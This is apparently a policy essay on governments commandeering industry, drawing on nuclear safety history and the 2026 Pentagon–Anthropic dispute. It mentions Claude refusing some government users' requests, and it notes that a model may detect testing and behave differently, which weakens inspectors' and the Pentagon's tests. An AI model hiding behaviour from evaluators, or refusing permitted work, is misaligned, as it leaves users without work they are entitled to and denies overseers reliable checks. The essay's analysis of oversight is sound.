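On 27 March, after complaining about GM's pace and prices, President Trump ordered his health secretary to use the Defense Production Act against the company. By then GM was already hiring workers and ordering parts. In April the government signed a $489 million rated contract for 30,000 ventilators by the end of August, and the companies delivered them on time. The president's order probably had little effect on GM's decision to take part. The rating may have mattered more, because it gave GM a claim on scarce parts that hospitals and rival manufacturers also wanted.

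GM's task was easier than Emergent's for several reasons. GM copied a machine that Ventec had already designed and sold to hospitals, and Ventec's engineers, who understood what could go wrong with it, stayed closely involved. Workers could test each ventilator before it left the building. The pandemic had shut GM's car plants, so the company had idle staff and buyers with time to chase suppliers, and did not have to drop other urgent work. The government specified how many machines it wanted and by when, and left the design to people who knew it.

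The ventilators arrived on time, but by August doctors had learned to treat many patients without them, and most of the new machines went into storage. Ford and General Electric had built thousands of a much simpler model under another government contract. It was quick to make, but some specialists doubted that it could keep a patient with severe Covid-19 alive for long.

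## How secrecy and state direction affected safety in nuclear programmes

Unlike General Motors, which copied a ventilator that its partner already understood, the engineers who built the first nuclear reactors and bombs had no design to copy. They also worked in secret for governments in a hurry. These conditions make nuclear work the closest precedent for commandeering an AI developer, and they are why some people call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, after the American effort to build the atomic bomb. The safety record is mixed. Some secret programmes hid hazards from the people handling them, but the US Navy has run reactors since the 1950s, largely in secret, without a known reactor accident.

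### Uranium at Oak Ridge

Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bomb, while workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the kind of uranium the bomb needed. The army told each site only what it needed to know for its own task. Senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how a bomb worked, and most of their staff did not know what they were making.

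The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Los Alamos From Below*, described how secrecy nearly caused an accident at Oak Ridge. The plant kept mismeasuring its uranium-235, so his colleague Emilio Segrè insisted on going there to help, against the army's wishes. Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution through the plant and learned they planned to handle the purified material the same way. He asked them whether it would explode, a possibility they had not considered.

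If enough uranium-235 comes together, a chain reaction starts, and in a factory the burst of radiation could kill everyone nearby. The army knew roughly how much a bomb needed and had reasoned that the plant would never hold that much purified uranium. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium far more easily, so a small fraction of that amount is enough to start a chain reaction in a solution. The physicists at Los Alamos knew this, but they did not know how Oak Ridge stored its uranium until Segrè happened to find out while visiting on other business.

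Los Alamos calculated safe quantities and sent Feynman to inspect the plant. He found more danger than Segrè had reported, including boxes of uranium stacked on both sides of the same wall. The plant could reduce the danger simply by spacing the boxes out and adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions. The colonel in charge wanted him to give Oak Ridge these rules without the physics behind them. Feynman answered that people could not follow the rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless they were told the physics. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed to let him explain it.

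Oak Ridge's engineers then set up groups to do their own calculations and redesigned the new plant. Feynman told the story long afterwards and to entertain, but the danger was real. In 1958 uranium solution collected in a drum at Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction that irradiated eight workers, even though the staff knew the physics by then.

Compartmentalisation may also have slowed the project. Feynman took over a group of young technicians at Los Alamos who were running calculations on punched cards without knowing what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine problems in three months. He credited their new understanding, although the group had also gained a more attentive manager and learned to run several problems at once.

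### Spare channels at Hanford

The chemical company DuPont built the reactors at Hanford, Washington, that made plutonium for the atomic bomb. It took the job reluctantly, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Physicists calculated that the first reactor needed about 1,500 channels for its uranium fuel, but DuPont built 2,004. Only one company had a machine long enough to make the aluminium tubes for the channels, and it was busy making bomber wings. Bankoff (2004) recalled in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* that the government directed the company to stop and make the tubes instead.

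The reactor started up on 26 September 1944, ran well for some hours and then lost power until it shut down. The physicists John Wheeler and Enrico Fermi worked out that the reaction was producing xenon-135, a gas that had stopped it by absorbing neutrons. More fuel would overcome the xenon, and DuPont's spare channels had room for it. According to Bankoff, the reactor then ran steadily with about 1,950 channels in use.

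Veterans disagreed about who deserved credit for the extra channels. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room* credits George Graves, a DuPont engineer who pressed his colleague Crawford Greenewalt to ask for them. One veteran had heard that Greenewalt asked General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, who would get the blame if the plant failed, and that Groves promptly agreed to 500 more. Bankoff credited another engineer, Hood Worthington, and thought a margin of one-third was normal practice in chemical engineering. Some scientists had complained of DuPont's "excessive caution", according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Whichever account is right, DuPont kept its own engineering habits while working for the state and had enough standing to insist on them.

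The spare channels saved the plutonium but had little to do with anyone's safety, because the xenon had shut the reactor down harmlessly. Groves badly wanted plutonium, so he had every reason to fund a margin that made producing it more certain. People living downwind had no such margin. Hanford, then run by DuPont, released about 340,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of radioactive iodine in 1945 alone, according to a newspaper report reproduced by the campaign group WISE.

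### The Green Run

Hanford's workers extracted plutonium by dissolving used fuel in acid, which released radioactive gases. By 1949 they usually stored the fuel for 90 to 100 days first. Iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland, loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so only about one part in 2,400 remains after 90 days. On the night of 2 December 1949, they dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and still held about a quarter of its iodine-131. They also left off the equipment that normally removed most of the iodine. People at Hanford called this the Green Run because fuel that had cooled so briefly was "green".

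A few months after the first Soviet bomb test, the military and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, deliberately released radioactive material to practise detecting distant nuclear activity from the air. The cloud spread over south-eastern Washington and Oregon, according to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), which also lists twelve other planned releases at three sites between 1948 and 1952. Radiation from two of the tests at Los Alamos reached small towns 70 miles away.

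Officials at Hanford understood the hazard, whereas nobody on site at Oak Ridge had. The presidential committee that investigated the releases in the 1990s found that Hanford already had guidelines for judging the risk, and that the people responsible understood their duty to limit it (Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report*). Because the test was secret, they never had to defend the risk to the people who would breathe the iodine or drink milk from local cows.

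Those people learned of the Green Run only after February 1986, when the Department of Energy released 19,000 pages on Hanford's early years at activists' request. Reporters and residents found references to it in the documents. Mark Goodman, who studied the releases for the committee, found that the Atomic Energy Commission's insurance branch had a formal role in deciding what to declassify, to protect the commission and its officials from lawsuits. The army also hid tests of radiological weapons in Utah from nearby residents until 1994, mainly to avoid alarming them, and Goodman found no sign of a national security motive.

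The Green Run released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine, a small part of Hanford's pollution. Hanford had released hundreds of thousands of curies in 1945, during the rush for plutonium. A later federally funded study did not find more thyroid disease among people with higher estimated Hanford doses, though the doses were hard to reconstruct. Environmental law now generally requires public review before such a release, but the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments was not sure that this would prevent another Green Run, because secrecy can undermine the review.

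### From Leningrad to Chernobyl

The Soviet Union built a series of large power reactors called RBMKs. Cooling water absorbs some of the neutrons in an RBMK, so if the water boils away, the reaction can speed up and boil more water. Operators controlled the reaction by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core. Most rods had graphite attached below them. When a fully raised rod came down, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly strengthened the reaction there. The emergency rods also took 18 seconds to go all the way in. The reactor was therefore most dangerous when operators had raised nearly all the rods.

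On 30 November 1975 an operator at the Leningrad plant disconnected the wrong turbine and the reactor shut down automatically. Xenon built up, as it had at Hanford. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024) reconstructed what followed, mostly from memoirs, in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*. Waiting for the xenon to decay would have reduced the plant's electricity output and perhaps lost the shift its bonus, so the operators broke the rules, raised almost all the control rods and restarted the reactor. Power surged in one part of the core, a fuel channel burst and radioactive material escaped.

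The secretive ministry that ran the Soviet weapons programme owned the plant and investigated the accident itself. The energy ministry was preparing to run the same kind of reactor at Chernobyl, but its staff could not join the investigation or read the inquiry's papers. A trainee from Chernobyl who came to the control room the next day could not see the log, because the director had forbidden his staff to share such information with the energy ministry. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel.

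The weapons ministry's experts privately knew that RBMK reactors had safety problems. In 1976 a commission set up by the ministry called for more work on the emergency shutdown system, and one institute wanted an additional, faster system. In 1991 a Soviet commission found that nobody had carried out the recommendations and that the people operating RBMK plants had never learned the real causes of the Leningrad accident. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, includes the 1991 commission's findings.

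Some of the lessons did reach Chernobyl, in the form of a rule that operators had to shut the reactor down if the core held fewer than the equivalent of fifteen control rods. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the fatal test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff thought the rule was meant to help them spread power evenly through the core. He had good reason to shift the blame, but the IAEA's advisers also concluded that the operators did not know how strongly the number of rods affected the reactor's stability. Feynman had warned the colonel at Oak Ridge that workers could not be expected to follow safety rules they did not understand.

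During the test on 26 April 1986, the operators let the margin fall to about eight rods. They pressed the emergency shutdown button, and about three seconds later the instruments showed power rising out of control. The IAEA's advisers thought the rods' descent was probably the decisive factor, although nobody knows for certain what started the surge.

More openness about Leningrad might have prevented the Chernobyl accident, but it might not have been enough. In 1983 engineers at another plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, discovered that the control rods could strengthen the reaction as they entered the core. The chief design organisation warned every RBMK plant and said it would restrict how far operators could raise the rods, but it never did. Nobody outside the organisation made it act, and the IAEA's advisers found that the Soviet Union had no strong, independent nuclear regulator. The advisers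 still blamed the operators for changing the test plan on the spot when they could not reach the intended power.

### The loss of the *Thresher*

On 10 April 1963 the American submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the navy's best guess at the cause. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. At her last refit, the shipyard tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, on condition that the testing did not delay the ship. Fourteen per cent were substandard, which suggests the whole submarine had more than 400 bad joints. At least one probably failed. Seawater short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

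Within two months the navy created SUBSAFE, a safety programme meant only to keep water out of submarines and make sure they can return to the surface. It divides authority between three separate groups. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule but cannot waive a safety standard. Only designated technical experts can grant a waiver, and they must identify the risk when they do. A safety office audits the work. Before a submarine goes to sea, a certifying official checks that all the groups agree and that somebody has dealt with any dissent.

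SUBSAFE also requires a signed record of every relevant piece of work. The navy will not certify a submarine if a record is missing, even if the work was done well. Many designers and senior managers go along on the sea trials, which gives them a personal reason to make sure the work is sound.

Between 1915 and 1963 the navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. In the next forty years it lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which lacked SUBSAFE certification. Some of that improvement would have happened without SUBSAFE, because early submarines were primitive and the earlier period includes two world wars, but SUBSAFE probably accounts for much of the rest.

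The discipline had slipped by the mid-1980s, when reviewers found that past success had made people complacent and that staff had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The navy had by then made the audit office more independent, but inspectors who rely on records can still miss falsified ones. A metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma falsified strength tests on steel for submarine hulls for about thirty years before anyone caught her in 2017.

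### Rickover's reactors

A different organisation, Naval Reactors, is responsible for the submarines' nuclear power plants. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded it and ran it for 34 years. NASA (2003) studied its methods and counted 5,400 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. That record is impressive, but it partly reflects a narrow definition of an accident. It doesn't count the loss of the *Thresher*, which sank partly because she lost propulsion when her reactor shut down safely.

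Rickover's successors serve for eight years, the longest fixed term in the American armed forces. A director who approves a shortcut will therefore probably still be in charge when it causes trouble. The heads of field offices write to the director every two weeks, and captains of nuclear-powered ships write at least every quarter, so bad news can reach the director without passing through a manager it might embarrass. Important decisions need the agreement of the relevant technical managers as well as the programme manager. If nobody objects to a proposal, managers are supposed to look for objections.

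Naval Reactors pays its main contractors a fixed fee on top of their costs, with no bonuses. The operators at Leningrad, by contrast, were paid partly according to output, as were some of the welders who built Liberty ships. Engineers at Naval Reactors also write "Why?" documents to record the reasons for technical decisions. Chernobyl's operators might have learned the purpose of the fifteen-rod rule from such a document.

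### Secrecy, or nobody to check behind it

Secrecy does not always make a programme unsafe. Naval Reactors has a good safety record, though most of its technical requirements are secret. Warnings can also fail to reach operators when no secrecy law prevents it. In 1977 a valve stuck open at a civilian plant in Ohio and confused the operators. An engineer at the reactor's designer urged the company to warn its other customers, but it had not done so by March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and much of the core melted.

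The navy's programmes had people with access to the secret information, the knowledge to understand it and the authority to stop work, and their jobs did not depend on meeting the schedule. Oak Ridge had nobody like that until Segrè happened to visit. It was also lucky in its colonel, since a different officer might have sent Feynman home. The Soviet power programme had nobody with enough authority. In 2003 SpaceNews quoted Admiral Harold Gehman, who had led the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, telling Congress that NASA should not rely on senior managers to step in once schedule pressure returned. He wanted a permanent process for raising safety concerns.

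It is less clear that the checking body has to be completely independent. Naval Reactors develops its reactors and judges their safety itself, and no outside agency licenses them. The DOE Office of Inspector General did audit its sites for *Nuclear Safety at Naval Reactors' Facilities* (2016), and Naval Reactors still publishes safety reports, such as its *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (2026). The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2005), a federal watchdog, called it "a model program", but in a letter thanking the programme for its own reports. Naval Reactors' record suggests that keeping the checking body separate from the schedule can be enough if the organisation maintains strong habits, which is hard for an outsider to verify.

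Inspectors with access to secrets also protect only the people they have been told to protect, which in SUBSAFE's case means submarine crews. At Hanford, officials who knew the risks went ahead with the Green Run release of radioactive material, and another cleared official with the same loyalties might well have approved it too. Secrecy itself did harm there, because the neighbours could not object to a release they did not know about. The wartime secrecy orders on patents also did their clearest damage to outsiders.

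These cases are all famous, so they are a poor guide to how often secret programmes go wrong. People study Chernobyl because it exploded, and NASA chose to study navy programmes known for their reliability. Many secret projects that ran without incident have never been studied by historians. Some secret accidents may still be unknown, just as most of the world did not know for years about the 1957 explosion of a Soviet nuclear waste tank. The cases are better evidence of how secrecy can cause harm and what can prevent it.

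### An inspector at Larkfield

If the government took over Larkfield, it could copy the navy by appointing a security-cleared inspector for eight years and letting her block any release. She could make sure that safety tests took place, records were accurate and dissenting researchers could take their objections to senior leaders. Those powers would be worth having, and the government could grant them without making anything public.

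The inspector would have more trouble deciding whether the model was safe. Nobody can yet calculate how much freedom it is safe to give an AI model, the way Feynman's group could calculate how much uranium Oak Ridge could keep in one place. Researchers understand AI hazards less well than nuclear ones and have no agreed measure of safety. A model, unlike a pipe joint, may also detect that it is being tested. If Larkfield's researchers disagreed about an alarming result, the inspector would have no standard like SUBSAFE's to settle the argument, and an official with a deadline would probably favour the reassuring answer.

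Because AI models change quickly, she would also have less time to learn than the navy, which keeps a class of submarines for decades and adds each lesson to its requirements.

The government's own interests would help her with some hazards more than others. A navy has a strong reason to avoid losing its submarines, and a government would likewise have a strong reason to find out whether Larkfield's model disobeyed its officers. It would have less reason to look for harm to people outside the programme, especially if those people could not find out about it.

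## How the US government has pressed AI developers since 2025

No AI developer is known to have worked under a standing government order like the 1967 order that took up Diamond's herbicide plant. Since 2025, American officials have mostly pressed developers through contract terms, deadlines, public denunciation and requests for early access. The best-documented case is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which led to two court rulings and made months of private emails public.

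### Two exceptions

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, received similar awards that month, and OpenAI had received one in June. Security officials had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the Pentagon saw these limits as a security risk at the time.

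That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's objections in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and the company worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A better model might remove the concern about reliability. Whether existing law is adequate is a political judgement,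 and the Pentagon had a better case there for saying that a supplier should not be the one to decide.

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order turned a demand on one company into a rule for all of them, which probably made it harder for Michael to grant Anthropic an exception. He and Amodei kept exchanging drafts, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

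### Five o'clock on 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

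The two threats contradicted each other, since a DPA order would have implied that Claude was essential and a designation would have implied that it was too dangerous to use. The company still had to prepare for both, with three days to decide. Officials could carry out the designation more easily. A DPA order would have raised the unsettled question of whether the government can strike out a seller's usage policy, and it would have left the Pentagon depending on a supplier it had just coerced.

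Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added a boycott barring companies that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped an airline that flies troops from using Claude to answer its passengers' emails. The government's lawyers later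 conceded that no statute authorised the boycott.

Michael then wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Many agencies had already acted. The Treasury said it was ending all use of Anthropic's products, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with the company, and the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons paused work that used Claude. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and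 several billion dollars in 2026. The estimate was never tested, because on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the measures before her.

### The terms other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said the contract allowed all lawful purposes, cited existing legal limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and let OpenAI run its own safety software. Amodei told his staff that this "safety layer" was "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer. Axios had reported earlier that week that xAI had accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work.

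OpenAI's contract may give it some of what Anthropic wanted. OpenAI could use software it runs itself to block a use that it thought broke the agreement, while Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy on military customers. But if the only limits on use are those already in law, they disappear when the law changes, and Amodei had complained that the law on surveillance was already out of date.

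The public record does not show whether fear played any part in these agreements. The January rule applied to every supplier. A company might have accepted it for the money, because it agreed with Hegseth, or because it had seen what was happening to Anthropic.

### The Pentagon's case

According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic seems to have meant this as flexibility, but Michael thought it gave the company an approval role in military operations. No commander could sensibly plan around such a call if, for example, an air defence unit was using Claude to help sort incoming missiles from decoys during an attack at three in the morning.

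There is also the democratic argument that generals, unlike Amodei, answer to elected officials. On this view, Congress can change the law on surveillance if it is too weak, and a company that dislikes the law can decline the government's business. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, made a similar point after Lin's final ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a mission-critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

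The limits trained into Claude strengthen the Pentagon's case, because deleting a contract clause does not remove them. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority noted that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". Anthropic also trains Claude on a constitution, a written set of principles and values, and each new version of Claude could apply these differently. The Pentagon cannot avoid this by keeping an old version, since that version would soon be outdated. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges focused on how unpredictable the technology is. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

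Finally, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Press reports in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

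Anthropic had answers to much of this. The California ruling describes only one refusal in detail. It occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and involved the commercial version of Claude, not the one built for national security users. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said that the company might shut Claude off during an operation, but in another a week later he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from new versions.

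The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before they install it, and Lin noted that the government offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. The tests may still be less reassuring than she assumed, because a model can behave differently when it detects testing, and a developer that wanted to hide something would know the model better than the testers. The Pentagon therefore has good reason to care who trains its models. But that is true of every developer, and the government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The Pentagon's case for treating Anthropic as a likely saboteur was therefore weak, although it had a strong case for refusing to buy a model with conditions attached.

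Lin pointed out that the government could have just stopped buying Claude. The government replied that contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the military, so ending its own agreement would not have removed the model from its systems.

### Two laws with similar names for the same risk

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the designation Lin suspended rested on 10 U.S.C. 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect military systems. The other rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review an exclusion under that law. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the 2018 Act designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights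 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military gets AI in wartime. For most of the spring and summer, Anthropic was therefore designated a supply chain risk only under the 2018 Act.

The final rulings came a month apart:

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
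|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Government action | The designation under the 2010 law, Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott | The designation under the 2018 Act |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage and other subversion | Also to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
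| Notice to Anthropic | Due before the government acted | Notice soon afterwards was enough |
| Winner | Anthropic, on nearly every claim | The Pentagon, 2–1 |

Lin held that the 2010 law deals with covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on its terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped important safeguards. He was required to consider less intrusive measures, but the record contained only a statement that none were available. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

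The 2018 Act is broader. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, for good or bad reasons. Anthropic uses training to control what Claude will do, and may cause it to deny a function the Pentagon wants. Katsas wrote that this was enough because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The rulings can both be right about what counts as a supply chain risk. Katsas said that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. His own reading, however, could apply to any developer, because every developer trains its models to refuse something, such as help with making a biological weapon. Under that reading, an official who disliked any of those refusals could call the developer a supply chain risk, provided the official also found that excluding it was necessary for national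 security and that no less intrusive measure would work.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and thought it covered only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), calling the Act as now interpreted a potentially coercive procurement tool.

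The ruling gives officials a form of leverage that the DPA does not. Under the DPA, a developer can argue that a model without its usage policy is a product it does not sell, and it gets paid even if it loses. Under the 2018 Act, the government cannot force Larkfield to supply a model, but it can shut the company out of military work, without paying it anything, until the company changes its terms. The harm to Larkfield depends on how much of its revenue comes from the Pentagon and its contractors.

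### Disagreement about motive

The two courts looked at the same few weeks but contradicted each other on why the government acted. The motive matters because the First Amendment forbids officials from punishing a company for its opinions.

Katsas observed that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding without being penalized for it. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and acted only after Anthropic refused the clause. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion, including Katsas's conclusion that "the nub of this dispute was contractual".

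Lin observed that Anthropic had had its restrictions for as long as it had held its opinions. The Pentagon had used Claude under those restrictions for two years and praised it. The private talks stayed polite, and nobody in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling".

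The timing doesn't show whether the government was reacting to Amodei's refusal of the clause or to his criticism, because he made both in the same statement. The judges also differed on who bore the burden of proof. Lin required the government to prove that it would have taken the measures anyway, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial reason for them. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

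Anthropic's refusal to sign the clause could explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems. It does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop an airline from using Claude for its passengers' emails, and Lin's reading of the boycott is much stronger than the government's. The government also weakened its position by telling Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If that was the real worry, Anthropic could not have removed it by signing the clause.

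Under Lin's ruling, a developer that refuses a demand gains some protection by arguing in public, because officials must then show that they are not punishing it for what it said. Katsas's ruling treats the refusal itself as a lawful reason to exclude the company, so keeping quiet about it would not help.

### Rehearing and appeal

Hegseth reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, and Anthropic challenged that decision too (Foretek 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The D.C. Circuit's September ruling covered both decisions.

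On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that an American company now had less right to a hearing than a suspected foreign terrorist organisation. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided on the petition when he wrote on 20 November.

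In the California case, the government had appealed Lin's temporary March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Her final ruling can also be appealed, and the litigation could last for years. Until a court rules otherwise, the designation under the 2018 Act keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, while civilian agencies can use it.

Some parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's help. In April the company briefed senior officials on Mythos, its model with unusual hacking ability. Ten days after the model's public announcement, Amodei held talks at the White House that Anthropic described as productive. News outlets reported that month that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Mythos. Anthropic also gave national security customers free resources to help secure critical software. It might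 have hoped to repair its relationship with the government, but it was offering Mythos to many companies for the same purpose and might have provided the resources anyway.

### Thirty days of early access

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to the most capable models.

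Suppose Larkfield has a new model that is very good at finding software flaws and plans to give it to some banks and power companies on 1 October. The director of the NSA decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model", with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. If it does, Larkfield can give the government access up to 30 days before the banks and power companies get it, which means from 1 September. Larkfield and officials can also choose together which organisations get early access. The 30-day period ends with this limited release, and the public might wait much longer for the model.

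A month's head start lets agencies repair their own systems before criminals get similar tools. During that month, an intelligence service that breaks into foreign networks also has a powerful hacking tool that most defenders have never seen. The order calls for terms on confidentiality and use but leaves officials and developers to work them out.

The order does not compel Larkfield to take part, and under Section 3(c) it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But a company that has watched the Anthropic dispute may wonder what would happen if it declined, especially if it also sells to the Pentagon.

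It is hard to say how much the order changed what developers do. Two months before Trump signed it, Anthropic briefed the government on Mythos before releasing the model to anyone outside the company. The order set a procedure and a time limit for early government access. It is reasonable to suspect that companies now grant this access out of fear, but no public document shows an official threatening a company that hesitated.

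### Testing at the Commerce Department

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a small institute in the Commerce Department test their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and kept the agreements.

This work led developers to change their products. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the centre's researchers had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the model could have taken control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported that attacks devised by American and British government testers had led it to restructure some of its safeguards.

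These are the companies' own accounts, and both companies had reason to show that they worked well with the government. But the accounts describe specific faults and repairs, which is better evidence of an effect on safety than anything the Anthropic dispute produced. The developers had agreed to the tests and published some of the results, so this was not commandeering.

Executive Order 14409 gives the Commerce Department a smaller part. The NSA's director decides which models the early-access scheme covers, and the commerce secretary is only one of several officials to be consulted on the scheme's design. The NSA has more expertise in hacking than the Commerce Department, but its benchmark is secret, so independent researchers cannot check whether it measures the right things. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that deceived its users but was mediocre at hacking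 would not qualify as a covered frontier model.

### Pledges and export licences

Companies that already had internal controls, audits and board oversight could sign the September accord with Trump without changing anything. A signature alone does not show that any of the six signatories tested a model for longer or delayed a release. An audit that led a company to change its plans would be better evidence that the accord had an effect. A signature also does not show that a company signed under pressure, since an executive might welcome a pledge that bound her competitors too, particularly if she hoped it would prevent legislation.

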